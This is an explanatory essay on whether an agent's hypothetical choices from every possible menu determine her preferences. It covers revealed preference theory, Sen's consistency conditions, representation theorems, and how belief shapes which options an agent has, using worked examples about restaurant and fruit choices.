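# When Hypothetical Choices Between Options Determine Preferences

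## Preferences, options and hypothetical choices

A preference is an agent's ranking of one thing at least as high as another, all things considered. Other people cannot observe this ranking directly, so economists and philosophers have long tried to infer it from what people choose and what they would choose in situations that never arise. Whether those hypothetical choices are enough to determine a person's preferences is disputed, and the question arises even in ordinary decisions.

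Suppose Ruth goes out for Thai food tonight. She could have gone to the Italian place, cooked, or stayed in with a book. She could also have imitated a chicken or sung a Springsteen song, as Elliott (2021) observes of a similar case in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. People leave such options out when they describe a decision, but they are open to Ruth, so a full list of her options is very long. If she does what she likes best, an onlooker can infer that she ranks no other option above Thai food, but not how she ranks the others. With five options and no ties, 24 orderings of the other four fit her choice. With a hundred options, the number of orderings that fit has 156 digits.

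A person may not even have ranked all the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows that everyday preferences often have gaps, using the example of a person who has to pick one of five objects. If she knows that she prefers the first to all the others, she doesn't need to rank the remaining four. Ties are a further complication, since Ruth may have ranked Thai and Italian food equally and simply gone to one of them.

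The natural remedy is to ask what Ruth would choose from a different list of options. If she would go to the Italian restaurant were the Thai one shut, then Italian food presumably comes next in her ranking, and one can remove that option too and ask again. One can also ask which she would choose from each pair of options, such as cooking and the book. Her answers for every pair would seem to give her whole ranking, including the parts that tonight's dinner did not reveal. Theorists have to appeal to what she *would* choose because she will never face most of these pairs.

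### The terms

An option is something the agent can choose to do or make true in a given situation, and a menu is the set of options from which she chooses on one occasion. A choice disposition is a tendency to choose in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. An option-counterfactual choice (Elliott calls it an "o-counterfactual choice") is what the agent would choose if she had a particular menu. For example, Ruth would go to the Italian place if Italian food and cooking were her only options.

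An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≿ y, when she ranks x at least as high as y. She strictly prefers x to y when x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. When neither holds, x and y are incomparable for her, and her ranking is incomplete. Economists usually take the ranked items to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions, such as the proposition that Ruth eats Thai food tonight. The difference matters because a ranking of goods already depends on the agent's purposes and beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter.

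We can construct a second ranking, the counterfactual choice ranking, from the agent's choice dispositions alone. It ranks x at least as high as y when x is among the things she would be disposed to choose if x and y were her only options. The two are tied if she would be disposed to choose either. The construction doesn't guarantee that this ranking matches Ruth's actual preferences. The revealed preference thesis is usually used to connect them: for any possible menu, the agent would choose from it whatever she actually prefers most among its members. Her preferences tonight, with the menu she really has, are thus supposed to determine what she would choose from very different menus.

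### Belief in the background

Ruth's choice depends on what she believes and what she values. Decision theorists measure belief by credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and value by utility, a number attached to each outcome. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful.

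Suppose the Thai restaurant is superb when its regular cook is working and poor when he is away. Ruth gives the superb meal a utility of 10, the poor one 2, and a dependable Italian dinner 7. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence in that outcome. If her credence that the cook is working is 0.8, going to the Thai restaurant has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. This is higher than the 7 for the Italian dinner, so she chooses the Thai restaurant.

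Now suppose that the cook's van usually stands outside when he is in. Before she looks, Ruth divides her credence over the four possibilities like this:

| | Van outside | No van |
|---|---|---|
| Cook working | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Cook away | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Ruth looks and sees no van. Conditionalising on this evidence means replacing each credence with the old credence conditional on it. Her credence that there would be no van was 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24, including 0.08 for the cook working with no van there, so her new credence that he is working is 0.08 / 0.24, or one third. The expected utility of the Thai place drops to about 4.7, and she now prefers the Italian one. Her preference has reversed, even though she values each kind of meal as much as before, because preferences between options depend on both credences and utilities.

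If she saw no van, she would go to the Italian restaurant. This is an evidence-counterfactual choice, which is how she would behave if her evidence were different. Both restaurants would still be options. If the Thai restaurant had burned down, her options would have changed. The two kinds of hypothetical are easy to confuse because the loss of an option usually comes with evidence of the loss.

We can also infer little about a person's beliefs from a single choice. With the utilities above, Ruth would go to the Thai place if her credence that the cook is in were over 0.625. If she liked Italian food less and gave it a utility of only 3, she would go at any credence over 0.125. An onlooker who sees her walk in therefore cannot tell whether she is confident that the cook is in or doubts it but dislikes Italian food.

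### Two projects that need the inference

The first project belongs to economics. Early in the twentieth century, economists gave up measuring the pleasure that people get from goods and relied on rankings alone. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and starting again from restrictions on observable choice, with no appeal to the mind. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts what followed. Samuelson could not recover everything that the theory of preference implied about consumer demand. *Revealed preference and the utility function* (Houthakker 1950) recovered the rest by adding further restrictions on choice, which established that the two theories had the same implications for demand. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat 1964), a working paper that became a journal article in 1967,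 then gave a way to construct a utility function from a finite set of purchases, so a programme meant to eliminate utility now provided a method for calculating it. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad framework containing several sharply different versions rather than a single theory.

A shopper buys two apples at 2 each and two pears at 1 each, spending 6. One apple and three pears would have cost her only 5, so economists say she has revealed a preference for the bundle she bought. If the prices later swap and she buys one apple and three pears for 7, when two of each would have cost 6, she has revealed the opposite preference. No fixed ranking in which more is better can account for both purchases. By Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) present it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*,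 some continuous and increasing utility function fits a finite record of purchases if and only if the record contains no such cycle of revealed preferences, of any length.

Even here, the choices do not determine preferences on their own. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some assumption such as "more is better", every possible record of purchases fits a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles. The theorem also does not identify a single utility function, since many different ones will generally fit the same finite record. A fuller record would narrow them down. The fullest is a demand function, which gives the consumer's choice from every possible budget set (Wakker 1989). No consumer has ever faced every budget, so a demand function consists mostly of option-counterfactual choices, limited to the menus that prices and incomes can generate. Economists also need such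 choices for prediction, since they estimate a utility function from the menus they have observed and use it to forecast choices from menus they have not.

The second project, radical interpretation, is the philosophical attempt to work out an agent's beliefs and desires from facts described without reference to mental states. These can include every fact about the agent's body, surroundings and past, and about what would have happened in other circumstances. David Lewis, who gave the project its best-known form in 1974, later argued that facts about evidence and choice would always be compatible with several rival interpretations. Many other writers have turned to representation theorems to solve this problem.

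Decision theory works like a function T that takes an agent's credences B and utilities V and returns a preference ranking, T(B, V) = ≿. Two different pairs of credences and utilities could, in principle, produce the same ranking. A representation theorem shows that any ranking that satisfies certain axioms, including transitivity and completeness, comes from some pair of credences and utilities. In the theorems that interest interpreters, only one pair fits the ranking, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit of utility. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved the most famous representation theorems, and a 1981 survey by Peter Fishburn already covered 28 of them. The theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory is weaker, because a whole family of credences and utilities fits a single ranking.

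Preferences between bets can pin down a credence to within a narrow range. Suppose one bet would give Ruth a prize if the Thai cook is working, and another would give her the same prize if the winning ticket in a draw of a hundred is one of the first 79. She is indifferent between betting on any one ticket and any other, so if she maximises expected utility and is certain that exactly one will win, her credence in each is 0.01. If she prefers the bet on the cook to the bet on 79 tickets, and prefers a bet on 81 tickets to the bet on the cook, her credence that he is working lies between 0.79 and 0.81. The onlooker who saw her walk into the restaurant could not work out her credence nearly so precisely. But this argument relies on her *preferences* between bets that nobody has offered her.

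The interpreter first infers preferences from choices, then infers credences and utilities from those preferences. A representation theorem covers only the second stage. The first depends on something like the revealed preference thesis, which is a claim about how agents would behave rather than part of the mathematics. Elliott holds that enthusiasm for the theorems has hidden how much depends on that claim. He seems plainly right about this, because if option-counterfactual choices do not yield the agent's preferences, the interpreter has no ranking to which the theorem could apply.

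### Evidence, determination and definition

Discussions of revealed preference tend to run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim, which few people deny, is that choices are evidence for preferences. If Ruth eats Thai food three Fridays in a row when the Italian restaurant next door is also open, her friends have some reason to think that she prefers Thai. A much bolder thesis, sometimes grouped with this one, is that choices are the *only* evidence economists should consider. Beck treats this as the epistemological version of revealed preference theory and notes the standard reply that what people say about themselves and findings from psychology and neuroscience can also be evidence of their preferences.

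A stronger claim is that choices determine preferences. On this view, two agents who would choose alike from every menu must have the same preference ranking. This leaves open what a preference is. The number of rings in a trunk may determine a tree's age, but being eighty years old is not the same as having eighty rings. Similarly, preferences might be states of mind that produce choices, and an agent's full set of choice dispositions might still be enough to work out what she prefers.

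The strongest claim is that preferences are nothing but choice dispositions. On this view, to say that Ruth prefers Thai to Italian food is just to say that she would choose Thai in certain circumstances. Beck calls this the ontological version and takes its defenders to be speaking only of preferences in economics, so they can still use the everyday word "preference" for a state of mind.

If preferences are choice dispositions, then those dispositions trivially determine them. But determination doesn't imply identity, so someone who thinks that preferences cause choices, and therefore cannot be identical with them, can consistently accept determination. If determination fails, choices can still be good evidence of preferences, just as a cough is evidence of a cold without proving that the patient has one.

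The subject here is the claim that choice dispositions determine preferences, because both projects need it. The economist who extrapolates to new menus and the interpreter who wants a ranking to use in a theorem can each do without a definition of preference in terms of choice, but neither gets far with only the claim that choices are evidence of preferences. Determination concerns all of an agent's choice dispositions, observed or not. Nobody will ever watch Ruth decide between a chicken impression and a Springsteen song with no other options, which is an obstacle to collecting data but no objection to the claim that what she would do then fixes how she ranks the two tonight. To refute the claim, a critic has to show that two agents could share every such disposition and still rank their options differently.

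## How choices from every menu would fix a ranking

A list of what Ruth would choose from every menu does not include her preferences, so inferring her ranking from it requires an argument. That argument is short and valid, but it relies on five conditions that logic alone does not guarantee.

### The thesis in symbols

Let M be a menu, and let C(M) be the set of options in M that the agent would be disposed to choose if M were her menu. Economists call C a choice function. C(M) must have at least one member whenever M does. It can have several, because Ruth may be disposed to go to either restaurant even though she will go to only one. When C(M) has several members, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes them to be the options that a deliberating agent has not ruled out, whereas Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, take them to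 be the options she would choose under circumstances that the model leaves out.

In this notation, the revealed preference thesis as Elliott states it is that, for every possible menu M,

C(M) = {x ∈ M : x ≿ y for every y ∈ M}.

Here ≿ is the agent's actual ranking, and it stays the same however M varies. Elliott also has a more modest principle, that an agent chooses one of the options she ranks highest on the menu she actually faces. That is enough to explain why Ruth goes out for Thai food tonight. It doesn't imply anything about what she would do if she could only cook or read a book, since she might have had different preferences with that menu. The revealed preference thesis implies that she would then choose whichever of the two she ranks higher *now*.

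The counterfactual choice ranking, written ≿c, becomes:

x ≿c y if and only if x ∈ C({x, y}).

*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) also defines revealed preference by choices from pairs. Another common definition ranks x at least as high as y if the agent would choose x from at least one menu that also contains y, however many other options are on it. The two definitions agree if the agent's choices are well-behaved, but otherwise they can differ.

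### The derivation and its five conditions

If the thesis is true, an agent's preference ranking and her counterfactual choice ranking ought to coincide, so that x ≿ y if and only if x ∈ C({x, y}). The proof needs these conditions:

1. It is settled what the options are. Otherwise x and y do not stand for anything definite, and what an agent's options are may depend on her own beliefs (see "How an agent's options depend on what she believes").
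2. Every pair of options could be a menu. For some pairs there may be no possible situation in which the agent could choose either of them and nothing else (see "Whether every pair of options could be offered").
3. The agent's preferences would be the same if that pair were her menu. Losing all her other options might change her beliefs, and her preferences with them (see "Why a change of options changes preferences").
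4. She would choose what she then most prefers, and not act from habit or by mistake (see "Whether choices show what the agent prefers").
5. Ties and gaps in her ranking can be told from strict preference, although an agent who is indifferent, or who cannot compare two things, still has to do something (see the same section).

Condition 1 allows us to take any two options x and y. By condition 2, there is a possible situation in which the agent's menu contains only x and y. We write ≿* for the ranking she would have in that situation.

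Suppose she actually ranks x at least as high as y, so x ≿ y. By condition 3, she would still do so if her menu were {x, y}, so x ≿* y. Then x would be one of her most preferred options on that menu, and by condition 4 she would be disposed to choose it. Hence x ∈ C({x, y}).

For the converse, suppose that x ∈ C({x, y}). Then she would not strictly prefer y, because if she did, she would be disposed to choose y alone, by condition 4. So either x ≿* y or there is a gap in her ranking between x and y. Condition 5 lets us recognise the gaps and set them aside, which leaves x ≿* y. By condition 3, x ≿ y.

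Conditions 3 and 4 are easy to mistake for one condition because the revealed preference thesis combines them. Elliott's modest principle gives us condition 4 in every situation, including the hypothetical one, but only for the preferences the agent has in that situation. Without condition 3, the proof would end with ≿*, a ranking Ruth might have had on some other evening. For instance, someone who wants to avoid regret may rank two options differently depending on what else is on the menu. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that rankings which depend on the menu in this way can violate transitivity.

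Elliott calls the converse "trickier" because preferences need not be complete. The agent in his model values an option by averaging over the ways it might come true, weighted by his credences conditional on it. His preferences have a gap only when he gives an option a credence of 0, because those conditional credences are then undefined and the option has no place in his preference ranking. The thesis nonetheless puts the option at the bottom of his counterfactual choice ranking, since he would choose anything else over it. Elliott therefore concludes only that the two rankings are the same "more or less".

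Ordinary people have gaps in their preferences that are harder to dismiss. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a person cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Her *counterfactual choice* ranking has no such gap, because C({x, y}) always has at least one member. So x ≿c y or y ≿c x holds for every pair, however incomplete her preferences are. The ranking's completeness is therefore no evidence that her preferences are complete.

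If choosing means taking something ranked at least as high as everything else on the menu, then C({x, y}) would be empty for an agent who can't compare x and y, which the definition of a choice function forbids. The usual alternative is that she may choose any option to which she strictly prefers nothing else on the menu. She would then be disposed to choose either x or y, just as she would if she were indifferent between them. In the extreme case, an agent who could not compare any two options would be disposed to take any option from any menu, and so would an agent who was indifferent between all of them.

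### From three options to a hundred

Suppose all five conditions hold, Ruth's preferences have no ties or gaps, and she has only three options: Thai food, Italian food and cooking. She could have any of six strict rankings. Each implies a choice from the full menu and from each of the three pairs.

| Ranking, best first | All three | Thai or Italian | Thai or cooking | Italian or cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
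| Thai, Italian, cooking | Thai | Thai | Thai | Italian |
| Thai, cooking, Italian | Thai | Thai | Thai | cooking |
| Italian, Thai, cooking | Italian | Italian | Thai | Italian |
| Italian, cooking, Thai | Italian | Italian | cooking | Italian |
| cooking, Thai, Italian | cooking | Thai | cooking | cooking |
| cooking, Italian, Thai | cooking | Italian | cooking | cooking |

If Ruth chooses Thai food from the full menu, only the top two rows remain. They differ only in the last column, so we just need to know whether she would choose Italian food or cooking if those were her only options. If she would choose Italian food, her ranking is the one in the first row. No two rows agree in all three pair columns, so her choices from the pairs would have identified her ranking even without her choice from the full menu.

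Ties make a single choice much less informative. If ties are allowed, there are 13 rankings of three options, and six of them put Thai food at the top, alone or tied. An onlooker who only sees Ruth walk into the Thai restaurant can't rule out any of those six. If he knew that Thai was the only option she was disposed to choose, he could narrow them to the three in which Thai is alone at the top.

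With a hundred options there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. An interpreter who assumes that the agent's ranking is transitive doesn't need her choice from every pair. He can build the ranking by inserting one option at a time, comparing each new option with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until he finds its place. This takes at most 573 pairs. If larger menus are allowed, he can offer her all the options, remove the one she chooses, and repeat with the rest, which takes only 99 choices.

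Every method needs at least 99 menus. To learn how she ranks two neighbours in her ranking, such as the 83rd and 84th options, he needs a menu that contains both and nothing she likes better. There are 65,536 such menus, each consisting of those two options and some, all or none of the bottom sixteen. None includes any of the 82 options she likes best. Any procedure for recovering the whole ranking must therefore use menus very different from the one she really has, so it relies heavily on conditions 2 and 3.

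### Sen's two conditions

The table includes only patterns of choice that some ranking could produce. With three pairs and no ties there are eight possible patterns, and the six rankings produce six of them. In the other two, the choices form a cycle. For example, Ruth might choose Thai over Italian, Italian over cooking, and cooking over Thai. Her counterfactual choice ranking would then not be transitive, so it could not be identical to any transitive preference ranking.

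In 1971 Amartya Sen gave two conditions on choice functions that exclude such cases. The contraction condition, known as property α, is that if the agent would choose x from a menu, she would still choose x after other options were removed. If Ruth would choose Thai food out of a hundred options, she would choose it out of any three of them that include it. The expansion condition, property β, is that if she would choose both x and y from a menu, she would choose either both or neither after options were added. If the Thai and Italian restaurants tie as the best within walking distance and Ruth then also considers places she could drive to, the added restaurants may beat both, but they should not break the tie.

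Together, the two conditions are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if the agent would choose x from some menu that contains y, then whenever she would choose y from a menu that contains x, she would also choose x from that menu. One violation is the shopper whose choice between two bundles of apples and pears reversed when the prices swapped.

α and β together imply the axiom. Suppose two menus both contain x and y, and the agent would choose x from the first and y from the second. By α, she would choose each of them from the pair {x, y}. By β, she would then choose both or neither from the second menu. Since she would choose y from it, she would also choose x.

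If the weak axiom holds, the counterfactual choice ranking is complete and transitive, and it correctly describes the agent's choices from every menu. Schenone cites Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Sen (1971) for this result. To prove transitivity, suppose that x ≿c y and y ≿c z. The agent would choose something from the menu {x, y, z}. If she would choose z, the axiom implies that she would also choose y, because she would choose y from {y, z}. If she would choose y, she would also choose x, because she would choose x from {x, y}. So she would choose x from {x, y, z} in any case. If she would choose z from {x, z}, the axiom then implies that she would also choose x. If she would not choose z from {x, z}, she must choose x. Either way, x ≿c z.

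This proof needs menus of three options as well as two, because α and β compare a menu with a larger one. A hundred options form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and checking that the ranking also describes her choices from larger menus requires those menus too. Consumer theory, where Bossert and Suzumura (2007) locate the origin of the field, doesn't supply menus like these, because a shopper's menu contains every bundle she can afford, and that is never exactly three.

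Schenone gives an example in which choices from pairs fit a ranking but the choice from a larger menu doesn't. A shopper's choices from pairs of fruits rank apples first, bananas and kiwis equal second, and dates last. But from all four fruits she would choose either apples or dates. This violates α, because she would choose dates from the large menu but not from the pair of apples and dates. The two definitions of revealed preference also disagree here. Her choices from pairs rank apples strictly above dates. If an option counts as at least as good as another whenever she would choose it from some menu containing both, apples and dates are tied.

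Choices from pairs can also correctly predict the choice from a larger menu without forming a transitive ranking. Schenone describes a traveller who would choose Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. From all three she would choose Amsterdam or Korea. Her choices from pairs predict this, since she never picks a place when one that she would choose over it is available. But they do not form a transitive ranking, since Korea is level with both cities while Amsterdam is above Brussels. She also violates β: Brussels and Korea are level when they are the only options, but only Korea is still chosen when Amsterdam is added. One natural explanation is that she prefers Amsterdam to Brussels and can't compare Korea with either. Violations of β can therefore reveal an inability to compare options that no single pair would have shown.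 But this inability doesn't always lead to a violation, because an agent who can't compare any two options always satisfies both α and β.

Schenone separates the two kinds of failure with two axioms. The first axiom is that if the agent would choose only x from {x, z} and would be willing to choose z from {y, z}, then she would choose only x from {x, y}. It holds exactly when her choices from pairs form a complete and transitive ranking. The second axiom is that she would choose x from a menu containing y if and only if she would choose it both from {x, y} and from the menu with y removed. It holds exactly when her choices from pairs predict her choices from every menu. The fruit shopper satisfies only the first axiom, and the traveller satisfies only the second.

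*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) includes a similar result. Condition γ requires that if she would choose an option from each of two menus, she would also choose it from the two combined. If α and γ both hold, some relation between the options accounts for all her choices. That relation need not be transitive, and the traveller's is not.

An agent who violates these conditions may still have definite preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a polite dinner guest called Erna takes nothing when the only fruit in the basket is an apple, but takes the apple when there is also an orange. Her choices violate α, but not wanting to take the last piece of fruit isn't confused. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that no one can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the agent's objectives,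 values or norms. Erna's case supports him, because her manners explain her two choices.

Rubinstein and Salant discuss a procedure with a similar result. Someone choosing a hotel first crosses out any that has fewer stars and a higher price than another on the list, then applies a more complicated rule to those that remain. Suppose that this rule favours hotel A over B and hotel C over A, but B has more stars than C and costs less. She books C when offered A and C, but A when offered all three, because B eliminates C. She also books A over B and B over C, so her choices from pairs form a cycle. Someone who knew that she used a two-stage procedure could still recover both stages from her choices, but not by assuming that she prefers whatever she chooses. What we can infer from a choice function depends on how the agent makes her choices, and the function does not include that information.

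### Describing choices and identifying preferences

Suppose Ruth's choices satisfy α and β on every menu. Then, by the theorem, some ranking describes them, and that ranking is strict and unique if she would choose only one option from each menu. But it need not be the ranking she has in mind. Rubinstein and Salant call the ranking that describes an agent's choices her behavioural preferences and the one that expresses her attitudes her mental preferences. In their account, standard economics assumes that the agent sees the options as they objectively are, that she has behavioural preferences, and that these are identical with her mental preferences. Sen's conditions bear on the second assumption but not the third.

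Rubinstein and Salant illustrate the gap with a person who knows clearly what he wants and consistently acts to get as little of it as possible. If Ruth is like this and ranks Thai food above Italian and Italian above cooking, she cooks whenever she can, and goes to the Italian place when the only alternative is the Thai one. Minimising a utility u is the same as maximising −u, so her choices satisfy α, β and the weak axiom. Her counterfactual choice ranking is complete and transitive, but it reverses her preferences.

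Her friend Naomi really does like cooking best and Thai food least, and she always chooses what she prefers. The two women would choose the same thing from each of the four menus in the table and from any other menu made from these options, so no further choice data would tell them apart. Ruth's preferences could follow any of six strict rankings, and so could her choices, which makes 36 combinations. Her choices satisfy Sen's conditions in all 36 but reveal her preferences in only six.

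Rubinstein and Salant describe their example in terms of happiness, which makes a counterexample look easier to find than it is. An ascetic might avoid whatever would make her happy because, all things considered, she prefers a hard life. Her choices would then match her preferences. A counterexample needs someone who prefers Thai food to cooking, all things considered, and still cooks every time. Rubinstein and Salant suggest that the cause might be a mistake in the person's "operating system", a mental problem, or a rule of thumb unrelated to the person's preferences. The rule of thumb is the easiest to believe. If Ruth always took the first option in alphabetical order, she too would choose cooking over Italian food and Italian over Thai, but nobody would infer from this that she dislikes Thai food.

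We could ask her what she prefers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two ways of treating her answer. If the answer is just more behaviour, it is another choice, made from a menu of things to say, and a thorough minimiser who would rather tell the truth would lie. If it is a report of what she finds when she reflects on her own attitudes, it can distinguish her from Naomi, but it is then evidence from outside her choice function.

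The example shows that determination needs condition 4. Whether it refutes determination depends on whether such a person is possible. If preferences are nothing but choice dispositions, this Ruth prefers cooking, and we have described her wrongly. But in the functionalist theory that Elliott takes from David Lewis, a state counts as a preference for Thai food because of what it *typically* brings about, and a person can be in that state even if it has different effects in her. A lone minimiser is therefore possible, provided that most people in the same state would go out for Thai food. A population of minimisers is much harder to make sense of, because nothing would then make the state a preference for Thai food rather than a preference for cooking.

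## How an agent's options depend on what she believes

The proof that choices from pairs would fix Ruth's ranking starts from two options, x and y, and condition 1 requires that it be settled what these are. But an onlooker sees only Ruth's movements, not her options. If an apple and a banana are on a table and she picks up the apple, she has taken an apple, but she has also taken the thing on the left, taken the thing that looks like an apple, and left the banana for somebody else. These descriptions all fit the same movement, and each suggests a different preference.

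Elliott distinguishes behaviours from options. In his model, a behaviour is a fully specific way of behaving at a given time, while an option is usually a less specific proposition that any of several behaviours would make true. Ruth might pick up the apple with either hand, quickly or slowly, and in each case it would be true that she takes the apple. An interpreter can tell from the physical facts which behaviour occurred, but not which behaviours belong together as one option. There are 115,975 ways to sort even ten behaviours into groups.

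The description of an option also affects its expected utility. In *Objects of Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) imagines someone who finds a blueberry shrub but thinks its berries may be poisonous tutsan berries. Suppose a blueberry is worth 5 to her, a tutsan berry −50 and going without 0, and her credence that these are blueberries is 0.6. If we describe one of her options as eating a blueberry, its expected utility is 5, because she runs no risk of poison if she eats a blueberry. If we describe it as eating a berry from this shrub, its expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−50) = −17. That is worse than going without, so she walks on. An onlooker who used the first description would wrongly infer that she doesn't like blueberries.

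### The argument from belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has long argued that people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, illustrates the point with an apple that someone mistakes for a wax one. Suppose Ruth prefers having an apple to having a banana. The apple on the table is real, but she thinks it is wax, so she takes the banana. An economist who recorded a preference for bananas over apples would be wrong. Similarly, even someone who knew how much she likes apples couldn't predict what she would take without knowing what she thought was on the table.

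Let x be taking the apple and y taking the banana. Ruth ranks x above y, but C({x, y}) contains only y, so the revealed preference thesis seems to fail for an ordinary menu of two fruits. The most likely reason is that condition 1 is not met, because "taking the apple" does not describe either of the things she was choosing between. Conditions 2, 3 and 5 are met: she really faces this menu, nobody has changed it, and her ranking of apples and bananas has no ties or gaps. Condition 4 seems to be met too, since she chose what she most preferred out of what she thought was there.

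Beck counts what he calls the argument from belief among the two most common objections to identifying preferences with patterns of choice. He borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado cream and eats a whole spoonful. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would probably make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. Beck adds that many economic models contain a credence function as well as a utility function. If preferences were simply choices, we could work out what the agent in such a model chooses from the utility function alone, but we also need the credence function.

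One response, from the philosopher Francesco Guala, is to include beliefs in the account of preference. He holds that preferences are "belief-dependent dispositions" rather than behavioural regularities or mental states, and that these dispositions can have different causes in different agents. This explains Ruth's choice, because someone disposed to take apples when she believes they are real may well leave one that she believes is wax. But Hausman's point about inference still stands, since we can't infer anything about her preference for apples from her choice of the banana until we know what she believed.

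### Options as the agent sees them

Thoma (2020) argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that these examples show only that revealed preference theorists need a "limited mentalism" in their account of the options, and that they can still interpret preference itself behaviourally. In a passage Schwarz quotes, she proposes describing options consistently with the agent's beliefs about which actions are available to her and what they would lead to. On this approach, Sam chose avocado cream, and Ruth chose a banana over a wax apple, so we can correctly infer that Ruth prefers bananas to wax apples.

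The drawback is that we can no longer tell what someone chose just by watching her. Suppose Ruth's friend Naomi comes to the same table, sees that the apple is real, and takes the banana because she likes bananas better. Both women reach for the same piece of fruit in the same way, but on Thoma's account Ruth chose a banana over a wax apple and Naomi chose a banana over an apple.

Schwarz has two objections that apply even if we know what the agent believes. In the first, someone has to choose between a cup of water and a cup of petrol. She knows these are her options, but she is wrong about which cup is which, and she takes the petrol. "Taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" seem consistent with her beliefs about her options, but we shouldn't infer that she prefers petrol.

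Thoma could naturally reply that the requirement applies to each action separately, since the list of options may be consistent with the agent's beliefs even when we have matched its members to the wrong movements. The agent believes that the cup on the left contains water, so we contradict her beliefs if we describe taking that cup as taking petrol. If we instead describe it as taking water, we get the right preference. This reply works, but it requires a way to pick out each action that leaves open what is in the cup, such as "taking the cup on the left".

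Schwarz's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Ruth might merely suspect that the apple is wax. Suppose an apple is worth 10 to her, a banana 6 and a wax apple 0, and her credence that the apple is wax is 0.3. Reaching for the apple has an expected utility of 7, so she takes it. Now suppose she has bad teeth and biting into wax would be worth −10. The expected utility falls to 4, so she takes the banana. Her suspicion is equally strong in both cases, and in neither does she believe outright that the apple is wax or that it is real. "Taking an apple" leaves out the risk that it is wax, and "taking a wax apple" leaves out the 0.7 chance she gives to its being real. No description in terms of what she believes or disbelieves outright would predict both choices, because they depend on how confident she is and how bad the mistake would be.

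### Acts that carry the uncertainty

Savage's version of decision theory can represent such suspicions. He treats an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, so reaching for the apple gives Ruth an apple if it is real and a wax apple if it isn't. Taking the banana is a constant act, which has the same outcome in every state. Her credences about the states represent her uncertainty. When she takes the banana, we infer only that she ranks this constant act above the gamble of reaching for the apple, which is true whether she merely suspects the apple is wax or is convinced of it.

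Schwarz concludes that Hausman's argument may not apply to theories of this kind. He also doubts that it applies to simpler theories, since a theory that infers only a ranking of goods normally assumes that people know which goods they will get. That defence is fair, but it limits the simpler theories to people who don't make Ruth's mistake.

Schwarz thinks that a real problem remains, though: what entitles us to assign one of these functions to Ruth's behaviour? Consider three of them.

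| | If the apple is real | If it is wax |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the apple | an apple | a wax apple |
| Taking the banana | a banana | a banana |
| The apple/banana function | an apple | a banana |

There are nine functions from the two states to the three outcomes. The apple/banana function in the last row is well defined, but nothing Ruth can do at this table corresponds to it. We can't exclude it by looking at what she gets. The apple is real, so if she picks it up she gets an apple, and three of the nine functions have that result, including this one. They differ only in what she would have got if the apple had been wax.

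To say what the same act would have produced in the other state, we need a description of the act that fits both states. "Taking the thing that looks like an apple" and "taking the thing on the left" both fit, but "taking an apple" doesn't, because she couldn't take an apple if the only apple were wax. Schwarz calls descriptions that fit both states special descriptions. The apple/banana function is not on her menu because no special description of anything she can do, combined with the two states, yields those outcomes. So an interpreter has to find suitable descriptions of her acts before he can assign functions to them.

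Schwarz suggests taking the states from Lewis, who defined a state as a maximally specific proposition about how the things an agent cares about depend on her present actions. Each state specifies the outcome each act would have. If Ruth's acts are taking the thing on the left and taking the thing on the right, and each could lead to any of the three outcomes, there are nine states. There are then 3⁹ = 19,683 functions from states to outcomes, and exactly two are options she has. Taking the thing on the left is the function that assigns to each state the outcome that state specifies for that act. An interpreter could write down both functions without knowing how probable Ruth thinks any of the states are, but he would still need to know which outcomes she distinguishes, and how finely (see "Whether every pair of options could be offered").

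This seems to be the revealed preference theorist's best chance of listing the options before knowing the agent's beliefs. It depends on finding the special descriptions, and Schwarz thinks there are often none. Suppose Ruth gives a little credence to the possibility that her arms have just become paralysed. If they had, she could not take the thing on the left, so that description doesn't fit every state she considers possible. We could say instead that she tries to take it, but there might be another state in which she couldn't even try.

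### What an option has to be

We need a general account of options to deal with such cases, and the obvious account is that an agent's options are the acts she can perform. Schwarz explains "can" by contrasting someone who has fallen out of a helicopter, who will go down whatever she wants, with a hiker at a junction, whose path depends on her beliefs and desires. In his sense, an agent can perform an act if some decision would bring it about and she would make that decision given suitably different beliefs or desires. He calls these acts her objective options, and they do not depend on what she currently believes.

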